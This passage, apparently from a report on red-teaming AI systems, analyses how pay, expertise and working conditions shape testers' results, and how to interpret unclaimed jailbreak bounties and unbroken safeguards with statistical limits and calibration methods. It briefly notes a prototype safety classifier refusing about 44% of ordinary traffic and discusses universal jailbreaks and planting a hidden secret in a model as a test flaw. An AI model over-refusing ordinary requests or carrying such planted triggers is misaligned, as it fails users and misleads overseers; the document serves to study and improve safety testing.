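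Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The researchers distinguish between a model doing what the tester asked and a model producing something that could cause harm. Paying testers for the first would reward them even for getting instructions that don't work. That is acceptable if the organiser wants to test whether the model will comply, but it would be misleading in an estimate of how much the model could help an attacker.

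Human judges don't entirely solve the problem. A programmer can check whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on training AI systems with human ratings, people gave equivalent prompts very different harm ratings depending on the wording, sometimes 100 points apart. An organiser who pays red-teamers based on human ratings may therefore reward alarming wording over dangerous content, especially if the raters know little about the subject.

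Novelty is also difficult to score. In the experiments by Rehse and colleagues, the novelty score compared the meaning of the replies, not the methods used to obtain them. A tester who used one weakness to produce abuse on ten subjects could get ten high scores, while someone who found a second weakness but produced similar text would get a low one. Average novelty was similar across the approaches participants used. The score also tended to fall as the group's collection grew, so in April people who took part later could expect to earn less for the same work.

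### Easy and repeated findings

Crowdworkers can also distort the results when their pay depends only on how many tasks they complete. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic noticed that some workers wrote a single template and changed a word or two each time, which let them submit many attempts without considering whether any would be useful. The researchers thought these workers were trying to maximise their earnings by completing as many tasks as possible in the time available.

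A hypothetical example shows how different payment schemes would treat two workers. One works carefully, spending ten minutes on each attempt and succeeding 30% of the time. The other reuses a template, spending one minute on each attempt and succeeding 5% of the time, always through the same weakness.

| Result after an hour | Careful worker | Template worker |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 6 | 60 |
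| Successes | 1.8 | 3 |
| Different weaknesses found | 1.8 | 1 |
| Earnings at £1 an attempt | £6 | £60 |
| Earnings at £10 a success | £18 | £30 |
| Earnings at £10 a different weakness | £18 | £10 |

Paying for success reduces the template worker's advantage but does not remove it. Only the last scheme favours the careful worker, and it requires the organiser to decide whether two findings are the same. The organiser can do this after the exercise, with help from someone who understands the system, instead of showing testers a novelty score while they work. That might avoid overloading testers, but they would have to wait to learn what they had earned.

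Repetition also changes the estimate of risk. If every worker in the example is careful, 30% of attempts succeed and the organiser gets 1.8 successes per hour of work. If half switch to templates, only about 7% of attempts succeed, but the organiser gets 2.4 successes per hour. The same AI system would then look much safer when judged by the share of attempts that succeed, and somewhat more dangerous when judged by successes per hour.

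In the experiments by Rehse and colleagues, repeated findings may have been less of a problem than the economists feared. The harm-only group could earn three bonuses for using the same trick in all three chats, yet its replies were about as novel on average as those of the group paid for novelty. Half an hour may be too short to find a reliable trick and exploit it. Professional testers who work on one system for weeks would have more opportunity to do so.

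### Crowds, specialists and professionals

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes the very different groups of red-teamers that AI companies have used. In a 2022 study, Anthropic had several hundred untrained crowdworkers both attack the model and judge its replies. OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, most of them from cybersecurity or from teams that deal with online abuse. The same year, over 2,000 volunteers, ranging from industry red-teamers to children, tested models at the hacking conference DEF CON.

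A large group can partly make up for its members' lack of skill. Suppose each crowdworker has a 1% chance of finding a serious weakness, and each expert a 40% chance. A crowd of 300 would find it about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), slightly more often than a team of five experts, at 92% (1 − 0.6⁵). These figures assume that everyone searches independently. If the 300 workers mostly repeat each other's ideas and amount to only 30 independent searchers, their chance falls to 26%. Experts who trained together may have the same problem.

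Red-teaming exercises with different testers also tend to differ in other ways, such as their instructions, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of expertise. Feffer and colleagues had an AI attacker make 22,500 attacks on five models and varied only its instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm. People may respond differently from an AI attacker, but an organiser who gives experts a detailed brief and crowdworkers a single sentence can't attribute the whole difference in results to expertise. A fair comparison would give both groups the same system, instructions, hours and scorer, and would randomise pay within each group.

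Expertise can also change what testers consider worth finding. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who design or evaluate collections of prompts for red-teaming. Their professional backgrounds influenced whether they treated the work as open-ended exploration or as sorting outputs into categories. Sorting produces counts that are easier to compare between models, but testers who explore may find failures that no category covers.

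Which group an organiser should recruit depends on the risk being studied. A crowd can reasonably stand in for ordinary users when the concern is how often a chatbot will produce abuse. If the concern is a determined attacker, the crowd's average success rate is of little use, because one capable person may be enough. The organiser then needs separate results for each tester, to see how the best ones did and whether they could repeat their successes.

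### Working conditions and strain

Employers can limit what testers find, whatever the payment scheme. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who worked in red-teaming or close to it, more than half of whom had under a year's experience. One tester at an outsourcing firm recalled that managers had angrily ordered his team to stop its attacks. "They want the blue team to win," he said, meaning the defenders. At a social media company, members of a four-person team each monitored a set of keywords and kept their discussions to that list. If either team reported few failures, these limits would be part of the reason.

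The interviewees' organisations often tested products just before release, when a serious finding would be most inconvenient. In several of them, the same people looked for weaknesses and proposed fixes. Doing both jobs may help them understand a problem, but each finding can also create more work for the person who reports it. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common these arrangements are, and practices may differ in other countries.

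Gillespie and colleagues describe other conflicts of interest. Employees usually have secure jobs, but they may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request, and confidentiality agreements can prevent them from speaking publicly. Outside experts may receive prestige, job opportunities or free use of the company's models instead of money. An expert who hopes for a job or another invitation might hesitate to press an unwelcome finding. Companies also send some work to contractors overseas, who often have less job security and fewer legal protections.

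The work can also be distressing. Red-teamers may have to imagine how a harasser or a terrorist thinks, and then read what the model produces. Gillespie and colleagues, researchers at Microsoft, compare them to the content moderators who remove violent and abusive material from social media, some of whom have developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Red-teamers also risk moral injury, which is distress caused by acting against one's own moral code. Their essay draws on earlier research rather than new data, and they acknowledge that few studies have looked at red-teamers in particular.

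Testers who don't ask for help aren't necessarily well. Gillespie and colleagues criticise the claim that red-teaming events were safe because nobody used the on-call therapists. People may avoid counselling because of stigma or fear for their jobs, and professional testers with demanding targets may feel they have no time for it. Friends, family and other red-teamers may be more helpful, but confidentiality agreements can make it hard to talk about the work.

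Strain can also bias the results. Performance pay may make this worse, because testers often earn more for more disturbing output and lose money if they stop to protect their health. Letting people avoid certain subjects is a sensible protection, but it leaves fewer testers on the most upsetting ones. If 60 of 100 testers decline to work on a subject and the organiser reports only the total number of failures, the system may look safer on that subject because it received less than half the testing. Reporting failures per hour for each subject would correct for the missing time, but not for any difference in skill between testers who declined and those who stayed.

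## What an unclaimed bounty or an unbroken safeguard shows

A reward for breaking a safeguard may go unclaimed because the safeguard is strong, or because the people who could have broken it never entered or gave up too soon. Developers often publish how many hours testers worked without success. That number gives a minimum for how strong the safeguard is, as long as the testers resemble the people who would attack it.

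### How much a run of failures rules out

Suppose testers break a safeguard at a constant average rate of *r* successes an hour, and each hour's work is independent of the others. The chance of no success in *T* hours is then *e*⁻ʳᵀ. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of finding nothing is

*r* = 2.996 / *T*, or about 3 / *T*

After 3,000 hours without a success, this 95% upper limit is one success per 1,000 hours. If the true rate were higher, a test that long would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one success. The true rate could be far lower or even zero, so the limit is not an estimate of it.

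Hours worked by testers who could never have broken the safeguard provide no evidence about capable attackers. If only a tenth of the 3,000 hours came from capable testers, the upper limit on their success rate is one per 100 hours. At that rate, a skilled attacker would have a 63% chance of breaking the safeguard within 100 hours, compared with about 10% at one success per 1,000 hours. Red-teamers' skill varies so much that some such correction is usually necessary, but the total hours don't show how large it should be.

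The formula also assumes that:

- testers are as likely to succeed in their first hour as in their hundredth;
- they don't repeat each other's work;
- attackers have the same skill, tools and access as the testers;
- the safeguard stays the same;
- testers report every success, and the judge recognises it.

The first assumption fails when people must learn before they can succeed. Suppose each person needs at least 100 hours of preparation before a success is possible. If 150 people spend 20 hours each, none of their 3,000 hours could have produced a success. If 20 people spend 150 hours each, the total is the same, but 1,000 of those hours come after the preparation, and the limit on the success rate is one per 333 of these later hours.

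The second assumption fails when testers share methods. Testers who have all read the same guides may work for 3,000 hours but do only 300 hours of separate searching. Sharing matters even more after the first success, because a safeguard that takes 1,000 hours to break once may take the next attacker a few minutes if the first one publishes the method.

### Anthropic's private bounty and public challenge

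Anthropic has tested the same type of safeguard in a private bounty and in an open contest. The safeguard consists of classifiers, which are separate AI models that check what users ask and what the main model answers and block dangerous content. Testers had to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the private bounty in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic's web post about the same research, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the results of the public challenge, which ran from 3 to 10 February 2025.

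| | Private bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 405 people invited from 800 applicants | Open to anyone |
| Participants counted | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Hours per participant | 26 | 11 |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Top reward | $15,000 a report | $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak |
| Feedback | One retry after feedback, for most of the programme | Automatic grading of each answer |
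| Passed every question | Nobody | Four |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

It is uncertain how many hours testers spent on the private bounty. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total from usage logs and participants' own reports, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and warn that their estimate may be too high. Anthropic's headline figure is "over 3,000". The 3/*T* formula gives an upper limit of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours if testers worked 3,000 hours, and one per 1,570 if they worked 4,720.

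Whether the bounty found nothing also depends on the definition of success. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's, but nine did for more than six questions. Anthropic paid for partial results, so it spent most of the $95,000 even though no one earned the top reward. Sharma and colleagues think the best reports relied mainly on weaknesses in the grading. They excluded one apparent universal jailbreak because it resulted from a mistake in how Anthropic set up the system, not from a weakness in the classifiers. Excluding it is fair in a test of the classifiers, but an attacker wouldn't care which part had failed. Counting it as a success raises the upper limit from 3/*T* to about 4.7/*T*.

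The private bounty and the public challenge differed too much to show that open contests find what private bounties miss. The public challenge tested a later version of the system with eight different questions, all on chemical weapons. The earlier prototype was so strict that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. Participants in the challenge also learned from the grader whether each answer was good enough. Anthropic notes that a real attacker could discover this only by following the instructions.

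The two results also differ less than they seem to. The public challenge produced one clear universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. At that rate, a 3,000-hour test would produce none 44% of the time, so the private bounty could easily have produced none even if its system had been no stronger than the one in the public challenge.

The challenge also shows how misleading an early stop can be. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. If participants spread their hours evenly over the week, they had spent about 2,640 hours without a success by the end of the fifth day, which would have put the upper limit on the success rate at roughly one per 880 hours. The actual rate in the last two days was about one per 260 hours. If the rate had been constant, the chance of all four successes falling in those two days would have been less than 1%. Participants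 probably got better with practice, but Anthropic didn't announce the cash prizes until the third day, so some may also have started trying harder.

### What later tests found

Anthropic ran further private bounties on later versions, with top rewards between $25,000 and $35,000. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare four versions in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They count an attack as high-risk if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions, and as universal if it gets them for all eight.

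| Version | Queries by testers | High-risk attacks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single combined classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The first row covers a less strict implementation of the design that had survived the first bounty. Testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of its four universal jailbreaks, and the one against the combined classifier took 100 hours. Participants in the first bounty worked for about 26 hours on average. Many would therefore have stopped before the point where these later testers succeeded, though a few probably worked much longer than average.

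Tests of the two-stage system give the clearest reason not to rely on an unclaimed bounty. Bounty participants sent the system 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Those experts had skills, equipment or motives that the bounty had not attracted.

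Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. This puts the upper limit on the rate of finding one at one per 579 hours, a weaker limit than the first bounty's because the test was shorter. Cunningham and colleagues call the system the most robust of the four, mainly because of its low rate of high-risk attacks per query. But that rate is based on a single attack. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the original design, chance would produce a result at least this favourable about 15% of the time, so the improvement is plausible but the bounty alone doesn't establish it.

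Counts of queries and hours can also include work unrelated to red-teaming. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from people whom the classifiers blocked more than 5% of the time, because some participants may have joined to use Claude for free.

### An open competition where everything broke

Red-teamers usually find at least one attack that works. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. Almost 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800 by trying to make AI agents break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces. They made about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 of which succeeded, and got all 22 models to break their rules.

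The prize money averaged about $86 per participant and less than $3 per successful break. These figures are low mostly because the models were easy to break, but also because the prize rules partly rewarded the number of breaks, which encouraged repetition.

Because so many attacks succeeded, the organisers could rank the models, which would have been impossible if every count had been zero. But OpenAI's o3 was added late, which may have inflated its failure rate, according to the paper. By then the testers had practised on the other models for weeks, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on another.

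### When a bounty is worth a skilled person's time

Whether capable people contribute any of the hours depends partly on the reward. The rule for when another hour of work is worthwhile also applies to a whole attempt. Let *p* now be the chance of winning, *B* the bounty, *h* the hours needed and *c* the value of an hour to the tester. Someone interested only in money will enter if

*p* × *B* > *h* × *c*

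A tester who values their time at $100 an hour and needs 100 hours for an attempt spends $10,000 worth of time. If their chance of success is 5%, the bounty must exceed $200,000 for the expected payout to be more than that. The $100 rate is reasonable, since METR paid experienced software developers $50 to $150 an hour.

Developers' bounties for biological risks have been far smaller. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) began the company's series by inviting experienced researchers to get ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that worked on all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top reward at $25,000 but used five questions. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) raised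 the top reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent.

| Top reward | Offered by | Chance of winning needed to justify 100 hours at $100 |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | Anthropic, first private bounty | 67% |
| $25,000 | OpenAI, 2025 and early 2026 | 40% |
| $35,000 | Anthropic, later private bounties | 29% |
| $50,000 | OpenAI, from July 2026 | 20% |

By this calculation, an expert with a 19% chance of breaking the safeguard would ignore even the largest of these bounties, $50,000. If ten such experts worked independently, there would be an 88% chance that at least one succeeded. The bounty could therefore go unclaimed even though a state or a rich organisation could hire all ten for about $100,000.

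Competition makes entry less attractive if only the first success earns the full reward. With no rivals, an expert with a 25% chance of success might enter a $50,000 bounty for an expected reward of $12,500. With four equally able rivals, the chance of being first falls to about 15% and the expected reward to about $7,600, which may be too little for the expert to enter. If all five make the same calculation, nobody enters. Anthropic's first bounty avoided this problem by paying for each report and for partial success, but participants still earned only about $20 an hour on average.

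The model underestimates how willing people are to take part when their time is worth less. A capable student who values an hour at $20 needs only a 4% chance of winning a $50,000 reward to justify 100 hours of work. People may also overrate their chances, or learn after a few hours that a safeguard is weaker than they expected. A bounty can therefore attract some skilled testers even if most would find the reward too small, but an organiser who knows only that nobody won can't tell how many tried.

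### What happened when Google tripled its top reward

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence on how bounty hunters respond to money. In July 2024, Google raised the highest reward in its long-running programme for ordinary software flaws from $31,337 to $101,010. The researchers compared the next six months with the previous eighteen.

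Google received reports of about 37% more flaws a month, but the tests didn't clearly show that the higher rewards caused the increase. The evidence was better for the most valuable reports. Reported flaws in the most important systems rose by three a month, while two Google programmes that kept their rewards the same saw no significant change.

| Type of report | Reports a month, before and after | Average payment, before and after | Elasticity |
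|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 9.9 and 15.3 | $2,292 and $7,558 | 0.24 |
| Exceptional quality | 1.5 and 4.7 | $5,064 and $13,017 | 1.34 |

For reports of exceptional quality, the estimated elasticity (the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in payment) was above 1, meaning their number grew by a larger percentage than the payment did. However, the confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 5.39, so the true elasticity could be below 1.

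The higher rewards didn't attract more newcomers. Established bug hunters shifted towards the most valuable targets, and a few of the newcomers were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants report flaws they happen to notice and care little about the exact sum, while a minority treat the work as a serious source of income and go where it pays best.

This fits the entry model, and it means the number of entrants is a poor measure of a test's quality. A larger AI bounty might attract the same number of people but be much more informative, because more of the hours would come from people able to succeed. It could also draw those people away from looking for other failures. At Google, the share of reports about less important systems fell.

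Wang and colleagues caution that outside events could explain some of the change. Google's software also had many flaws to find, whereas a given safeguard may have no universal jailbreak to find, whatever the reward. The data end in 2024, before AI tools transformed bug hunting.

### The price of a flaw as a measure of security

If higher rewards bring out flaws that lower ones don't, the price at which someone first sells a flaw might measure how secure the system is. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, argued that the cost of breaking into a system is an effective measure of its security, and that developers could measure this cost from the start of testing until they retire the product. Buyers could then compare products, and developers would have a commercial reason to improve them. *Economics of Information Security*, an overview of the field, suggests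 that a market for information about flaws might make products' security easier to assess.

A developer could apply this to an AI safeguard by raising the bounty for breaking it in steps until somebody claimed it. If nobody came forward at $50,000 but someone did at $100,000, the price of a break would lie between those amounts. That price is easier to understand than a count of failed attempts, and it can be compared with an attacker's budget. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, had millions of dollars, so a price of $100,000 would not have stopped it.

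The buyer sets the size of a bounty, so the size alone doesn't show how secure a system is. Google tripled its top reward in a single month without a matching increase in the security of its software. People were selling flaws to Google at both prices, so neither was the lowest that sellers would accept. An unclaimed bounty is more informative, but only if people who could claim it know about it, are allowed to enter and trust the developer to pay.

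A bounty can also go unclaimed on an easily broken safeguard because the person who finds the flaw sells it to someone else. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that a bounty is neither the full value of a flaw nor the cost of finding one. Higher rewards make it more attractive to report a flaw to the developer, but a buyer who wants to use it secretly may still pay more. For example, someone who finds a jailbreak in an afternoon might refuse a $50,000 bounty because a criminal group offers $200,000.

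A price can also go out of date quickly. The same paper argues that AI reduces the cost of coming up with possible flaws to investigate. If AI tools cut a tester's work from 100 hours to ten, the bounty needed to cover that work at a 5% chance of success falls from $200,000 to $20,000, and an attacker's costs fall too. A developer that left a bounty open for a year would need to know when people last tried to win it.

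The developer's rules also affect the price. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a forum post from 2026, reports that OpenAI's general safety bounty had rewarded only six findings, with a recent average of $250. It suggests robust systems as the most likely explanation, but also considers low awareness and a reluctance to pay. OpenAI required a reported weakness to work at least half the time, but a much less reliable one would still be useful to an attacker who could try again.

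### Reputation, secrecy and legal risk

Participants had reasons besides money to enter Anthropic's public challenge, which opened two days before the company offered any. They could enjoy the puzzle and compete in public, and Anthropic later published the winners' names. Public credit can be worth more than a modest prize to someone looking for work in AI security. In the entry model, if a public win adds $30,000 to the value of a tester's career, winning a $50,000 bounty is worth $80,000, and the chance of success needed to justify 100 hours of work falls from 20% to 12.5%.

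Secrecy terms can remove some of that benefit. OpenAI's biology programme requires a non-disclosure agreement, and so does Anthropic's current private bounty, according to the forum post. This is reasonable, because publishing a working jailbreak could help the people the safeguard is meant to stop. But some researchers may refuse to sign, especially if they worry that the agreement will restrict their own work. Even in a private programme, a developer could preserve much of the credit by naming winners without revealing their methods.

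Restricting entry lets the developer exclude people it doesn't trust with dangerous material, but it also excludes talented people with no track record. In Anthropic's first private bounty, fewer than a quarter of the 800 applicants became active testers, and some of the others might have been among the most capable.

Legal risk probably discourages careful people most. An invitation normally gives a tester permission to attack the system, but testing without one may break the developer's terms of use or the law. A 1% chance of a $100,000 legal bill adds $1,000 to the expected cost of an attempt, which raises the bounty needed at a 5% chance of success from $200,000 to $220,000. Criminals already accept such risks, so fear of the law may keep honest testers away without deterring the attackers they are supposed to represent.

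Secrecy also limits what outsiders can infer. When OpenAI doubled its biology bounty in July 2026, its announcement didn't include how many people had entered earlier rounds, how many hours they had spent or how many had won. The increase could mean that nobody had won, that OpenAI wanted stronger testers, or that breaking its newer models' safeguards would be more dangerous. Without the hours, a reader can't calculate even the simple 3/*T* limit.

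## How to calibrate testers and report their skill and pay

Readers learn little from the number of hours testers worked or the size of their reward unless they also know how skilled the testers were. Organisers can calibrate testers by measuring their skill and effort against a known standard, both before a trial, when choosing and training participants, and during it. They can also use the findings to estimate how much the testers missed. Several of these methods introduce new errors.

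### Screening and training participants

A screening test checks whether applicants know what the study assumes they know. In a trial about science graduates, a short supervised test would show how much of their degree they remember. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends such tests, along with attention checks. It also recommends that researchers set the criteria in advance and report how many people they excluded and why.

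A comprehension check tests whether participants understand the study. For example, the organiser might ask how much participants would earn if they finished two of the three tasks. A bonus can't motivate participants who misunderstand how to earn it, so for them the pay fails Smith's salience condition. The organiser can explain the terms again to anyone who answers incorrectly before work begins.

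Screening changes whom the result applies to. Suppose half of science graduates would pass a screening test, and AI raises their success rate by 20 percentage points but the other half's by only 5. A trial restricted to those who passed would measure a 20-point gain, although the average for all science graduates is 12.5. Applicants may also use a chatbot to pass an unsupervised test.

Organisers should screen people before assigning them to trial arms, because removing anyone afterwards, including people who cheat, can bias the comparison. The guidelines therefore ask for results with and without the excluded people.

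Paskov and colleagues judge that standard remedies from other kinds of trial largely work for recruitment but don't adequately deal with participants' skill in using AI. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) interviewed practitioners for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI systems' chemical and biological capabilities. For studies of the most an AI system could do, most practitioners favoured training participants or choosing people who already knew the tools. Some participants don't realise that they can send a chatbot a photograph of their experiment, while others rely on it so heavily that they forget they can search the internet.

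If the AI arm alone takes a course, measured uplift will include anything the course taught about the subject. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that training both arms might avoid this, and Active Site trained both. A test at the end would show the organiser who had learned something, not just who attended. Participants might, for instance, have to get a correct answer from a chatbot that starts with a wrong one.

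A few hours of training can't match months of practice. Training may also make participants better at using AI than the threat actor would be, and teaching the control arm to use AI makes it easier for them to cheat.

### Balancing skill between the arms

Random assignment balances skill on average, but in a small trial one arm can still end up with far more skilled people than the other. If 40 people take part, eight of them skilled, and the organiser randomly puts 20 in each arm, there is a 24% chance that one arm gets at least six of the eight. Suppose skilled people succeed 60% of the time and the others 10%. An arm with six skilled people would have an expected success rate of 25%, and an arm with two would have 15%. With that split, the arms would differ by 10 points on average even if AI had no effect.

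To prevent this, the organiser can stratify, which means sorting people by skill and then randomly assigning half of each group to each arm. Each arm would then get four of the eight skilled people. The guidelines recommend measuring participants' field knowledge and AI skill before assignment, and testing their knowledge on a task as well as asking them about it.

Stratifying works for only a few traits at a time. Five yes-or-no traits would split a trial of 110 people into 32 groups of about three. Stratifying also can't directly balance traits that nobody measured, such as persistence.

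### Reference tasks and older models

Stratifying makes the arms of one trial comparable, but it doesn't help readers compare two trials with different participants. The simplest way to allow that comparison is to have everyone in both trials do the same reference task without AI before the main task. If novices complete it 10% of the time in one trial and 30% in the other, readers know that the two trials use "novice" for different levels of skill.

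A reference task can also make a trial more precise. When the main task has a continuous score, adjusting for participants' reference scores reduces the unexplained variance by a fraction *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the two scores. With a correlation of 0.7, the reduction is 49%, so the trial needs about half as many participants for the same precision.

Researchers can also give an extra group an older AI model that earlier trials used. If this group gains less from the old model than earlier participants did on the same task, the new trial probably understates how much the earlier participants would gain from the new model.

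Red-teamers can likewise start with an old safeguard. Suppose earlier professionals broke it once every 50 hours, and a new team breaks it twice in 500 hours. The professionals would have broken it about ten times in that period, so the new team is working at roughly a fifth of their rate. If the new team then spends 3,000 hours on a new safeguard without success, that equals about 600 hours of professional work. By the 3/*T* formula, the upper limit on the professionals' success rate is then one per 200 hours, compared with one per 1,000 without the correction. The correction is still rough, because two successes are compatible with anything from about a fortieth of the professionals' rate to nearly three-quarters of it.

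Reference tasks stop measuring skill if the answers leak or everybody learns to do them. A team may break an old safeguard quickly because somebody has published the method. Skill against one kind of safeguard also may not transfer to another. Developers also withdraw old models. Preserving fixed versions for research, as practitioners in Paskov and colleagues' study proposed, would help.

### Effort records and forecasts

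Computer logs can record when participants started and stopped, how long they were active and how many messages they sent. Questionnaires record how the work felt. On the NASA Task Load Index, for example, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration.

These records can reveal whether people in the control arm changed their effort because they didn't get AI. Some may try less hard out of disappointment, which makes uplift look too large, while others may work harder to prove they can manage without it, which makes uplift look too small. The guidelines call these reactions resentful demoralisation and compensatory rivalry.

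Time spent and messages sent are imperfect measures of effort. A participant who is thinking or waiting for cells to grow may appear idle, and one who is struggling may send the most messages. People offered a bonus may be reluctant to admit in a questionnaire that they didn't try.

Adjusting the results for effort can also remove real uplift. For example, AI might help discouraged novices keep going, so that they work twice as long and succeed twice as often. Comparing only people who worked equally long might then show no uplift, even though AI would have helped an attacker who was about to give up. Under the guidelines, researchers should report results with and without adjusting for time.

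As another check, the organiser asks specialists before the trial to predict the success rate in each arm, given who is taking part and for how long. This makes it harder to claim afterwards that an unexpected result was obvious. Under the guidelines, researchers should also state the effect size they expect and list ways the trial might fail, such as participants not using the AI system.

Forecasters can be badly wrong, as when economists expected AI to speed up METR's developers. A missed forecast is also hard to interpret. If the control arm does much worse than expected, as in the Active Site trial, the participants may have been less skilled or motivated than the forecasters assumed, or the task may have been harder. Separating skill from difficulty requires results from several groups or tasks.

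### Separating a tester's skill from a task's difficulty

Education researchers have a similar problem when pupils take different exams. One solution is the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, which gives each person a skill and each task a difficulty on the same scale:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(skill − difficulty))

The probability of success is 50% when skill equals difficulty and rises as skill increases. METR's time-horizon formula has the same shape, with the logarithm of the time horizon in place of skill and the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty.

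Suppose students test safeguard X and break it in 10% of attempts, while professionals test safeguard Y and break it in 25%. X looks stronger. But both groups also tried a reference task, and the professionals did much better:

| | Reference task | Safeguard X | Safeguard Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 20% | 10% | 8% (predicted) |
| Professionals | 50% | 31% (predicted) | 25% |

On the reference task, the professionals' odds of success are 1 (0.5 / 0.5) and the students' are 0.25 (0.2 / 0.8), so the professionals' odds are four times as high. In the Rasch model, this ratio is the same for every task. The students' odds of breaking X are 0.11, so the professionals' would be 0.44, a success rate of 31%. Professionals would therefore break X more often than Y, so Y is the stronger safeguard. If the reference task has a difficulty of zero, X has a difficulty of 0.81 and Y of 1.10.

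With many testers and tasks, a computer finds the set of skills and difficulties that best fits all the results. Not everyone has to do every task, but shared tasks or testers must link the groups. If the students had tried only X and the professionals only Y, we couldn't tell whether the difference in results came from the testers or the safeguards.

The correction adds uncertainty. If 100 students and 100 professionals each attempted each of their tasks once, the raw difference between 10% and 25% would look statistically convincing but point in the wrong direction. The corrected difference in difficulty is 0.29, with a margin of error of about 1 if the four success rates are independent, so the evidence would be too weak to say which safeguard is stronger.

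The model also assumes there is only one kind of skill. A biologist may be better than a security tester at spotting dangerous advice but worse at getting past a filter, so a single skill score would misrepresent both. A third weakness is that the model can't distinguish ability from effort. Someone who gives up on the reference task because it pays a flat fee will look unskilled, and may then do surprisingly well on a main task that pays a bonus. The reference task should therefore have the same form of pay as the main one.

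### Estimating what red-teamers missed

Organisers can estimate how many flaws a team misses by planting known ones, a method called seeding that software engineers have long used to judge how well testers find bugs. For instance, an organiser could train a model to reveal a made-up secret in response to certain requests. If a team finds 8 of 20 planted flaws, its detection rate is 40%. If it also finds 12 real flaws, and real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the system has about 30 real flaws (12 / 0.4), of which the team missed about 18.

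The estimate is imprecise, because finding 8 of 20 planted flaws is compatible with a detection rate from about 19% to 64%, which alone puts the total between 19 and 63. A more serious problem is that people who plant flaws usually think of familiar ones. If the planted flaws are easier to find than the real ones, the estimated total will be too low. The organiser also has to remove the planted flaws before release and avoid paying so much for them that testers look only for those.

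The second method, overlap, needs two teams but no planted flaws. Ecologists use it to count animals by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If team A finds 40 flaws, team B finds 30, and 12 are the same, team B found 30% of team A's flaws (12 / 40). If it also found 30% of all the flaws, the total is 100:

total = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

Together the teams found 58 different flaws (40 + 30 − 12), so 42 of the estimated 100 remain unseen. The margin of error on that total is about 30 either way.

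The method assumes that finding a flaw tells you nothing about whether the other team will find it too. In practice, some flaws are easy for everyone. Suppose a system has 20 easy flaws, which each team has a 90% chance of finding, and 80 hard ones, which each team has a 10% chance of finding. On average:

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 20 | 80 | 100 |
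| Found by each team | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Found by both teams | 16.2 | 0.8 | 17 |

The overlap estimate is 26 × 26 / 17, or about 40 flaws in total. The teams have found 35 different flaws, so the organiser would think that only about five remain, when 65 do. The easy flaws produce nearly all the overlap, which makes both teams look far more thorough than they are. The estimate is too low whenever the flaws that one team finds easy tend to be easy for the other, and the error is larger if the teams have read the same guides.

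Teams with different specialities cause the opposite error. If one team searches for cyber weaknesses and the other for biological ones, they may find none in common, which would make the estimate infinite even if each team had found nearly everything in its own area.

Pay can also distort the overlap. A bounty that pays only the first person to report a flaw gives the second finder little reason to report it, so the organiser sees too few duplicates and overestimates the number of unseen flaws. An organiser who uses this method should also pay teams for reporting flaws that another team has already reported.

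Neither method can estimate flaws that none of the testers could have found. These flaws may matter most if the threat actor has skills or tools that the testers lack.

### A trial of AI access, pay and expertise

Calibration can correct for differences in skill, but it can't show how pay changes uplift. A factorial trial, which varies several things at once, could do so. The organiser would recruit novices and experts, and then randomly assign people within each group to work with or without AI and for flat pay or a bonus. Nobody can randomly make people experts, so expertise is only stratified. These are imaginary success rates for the eight groups:

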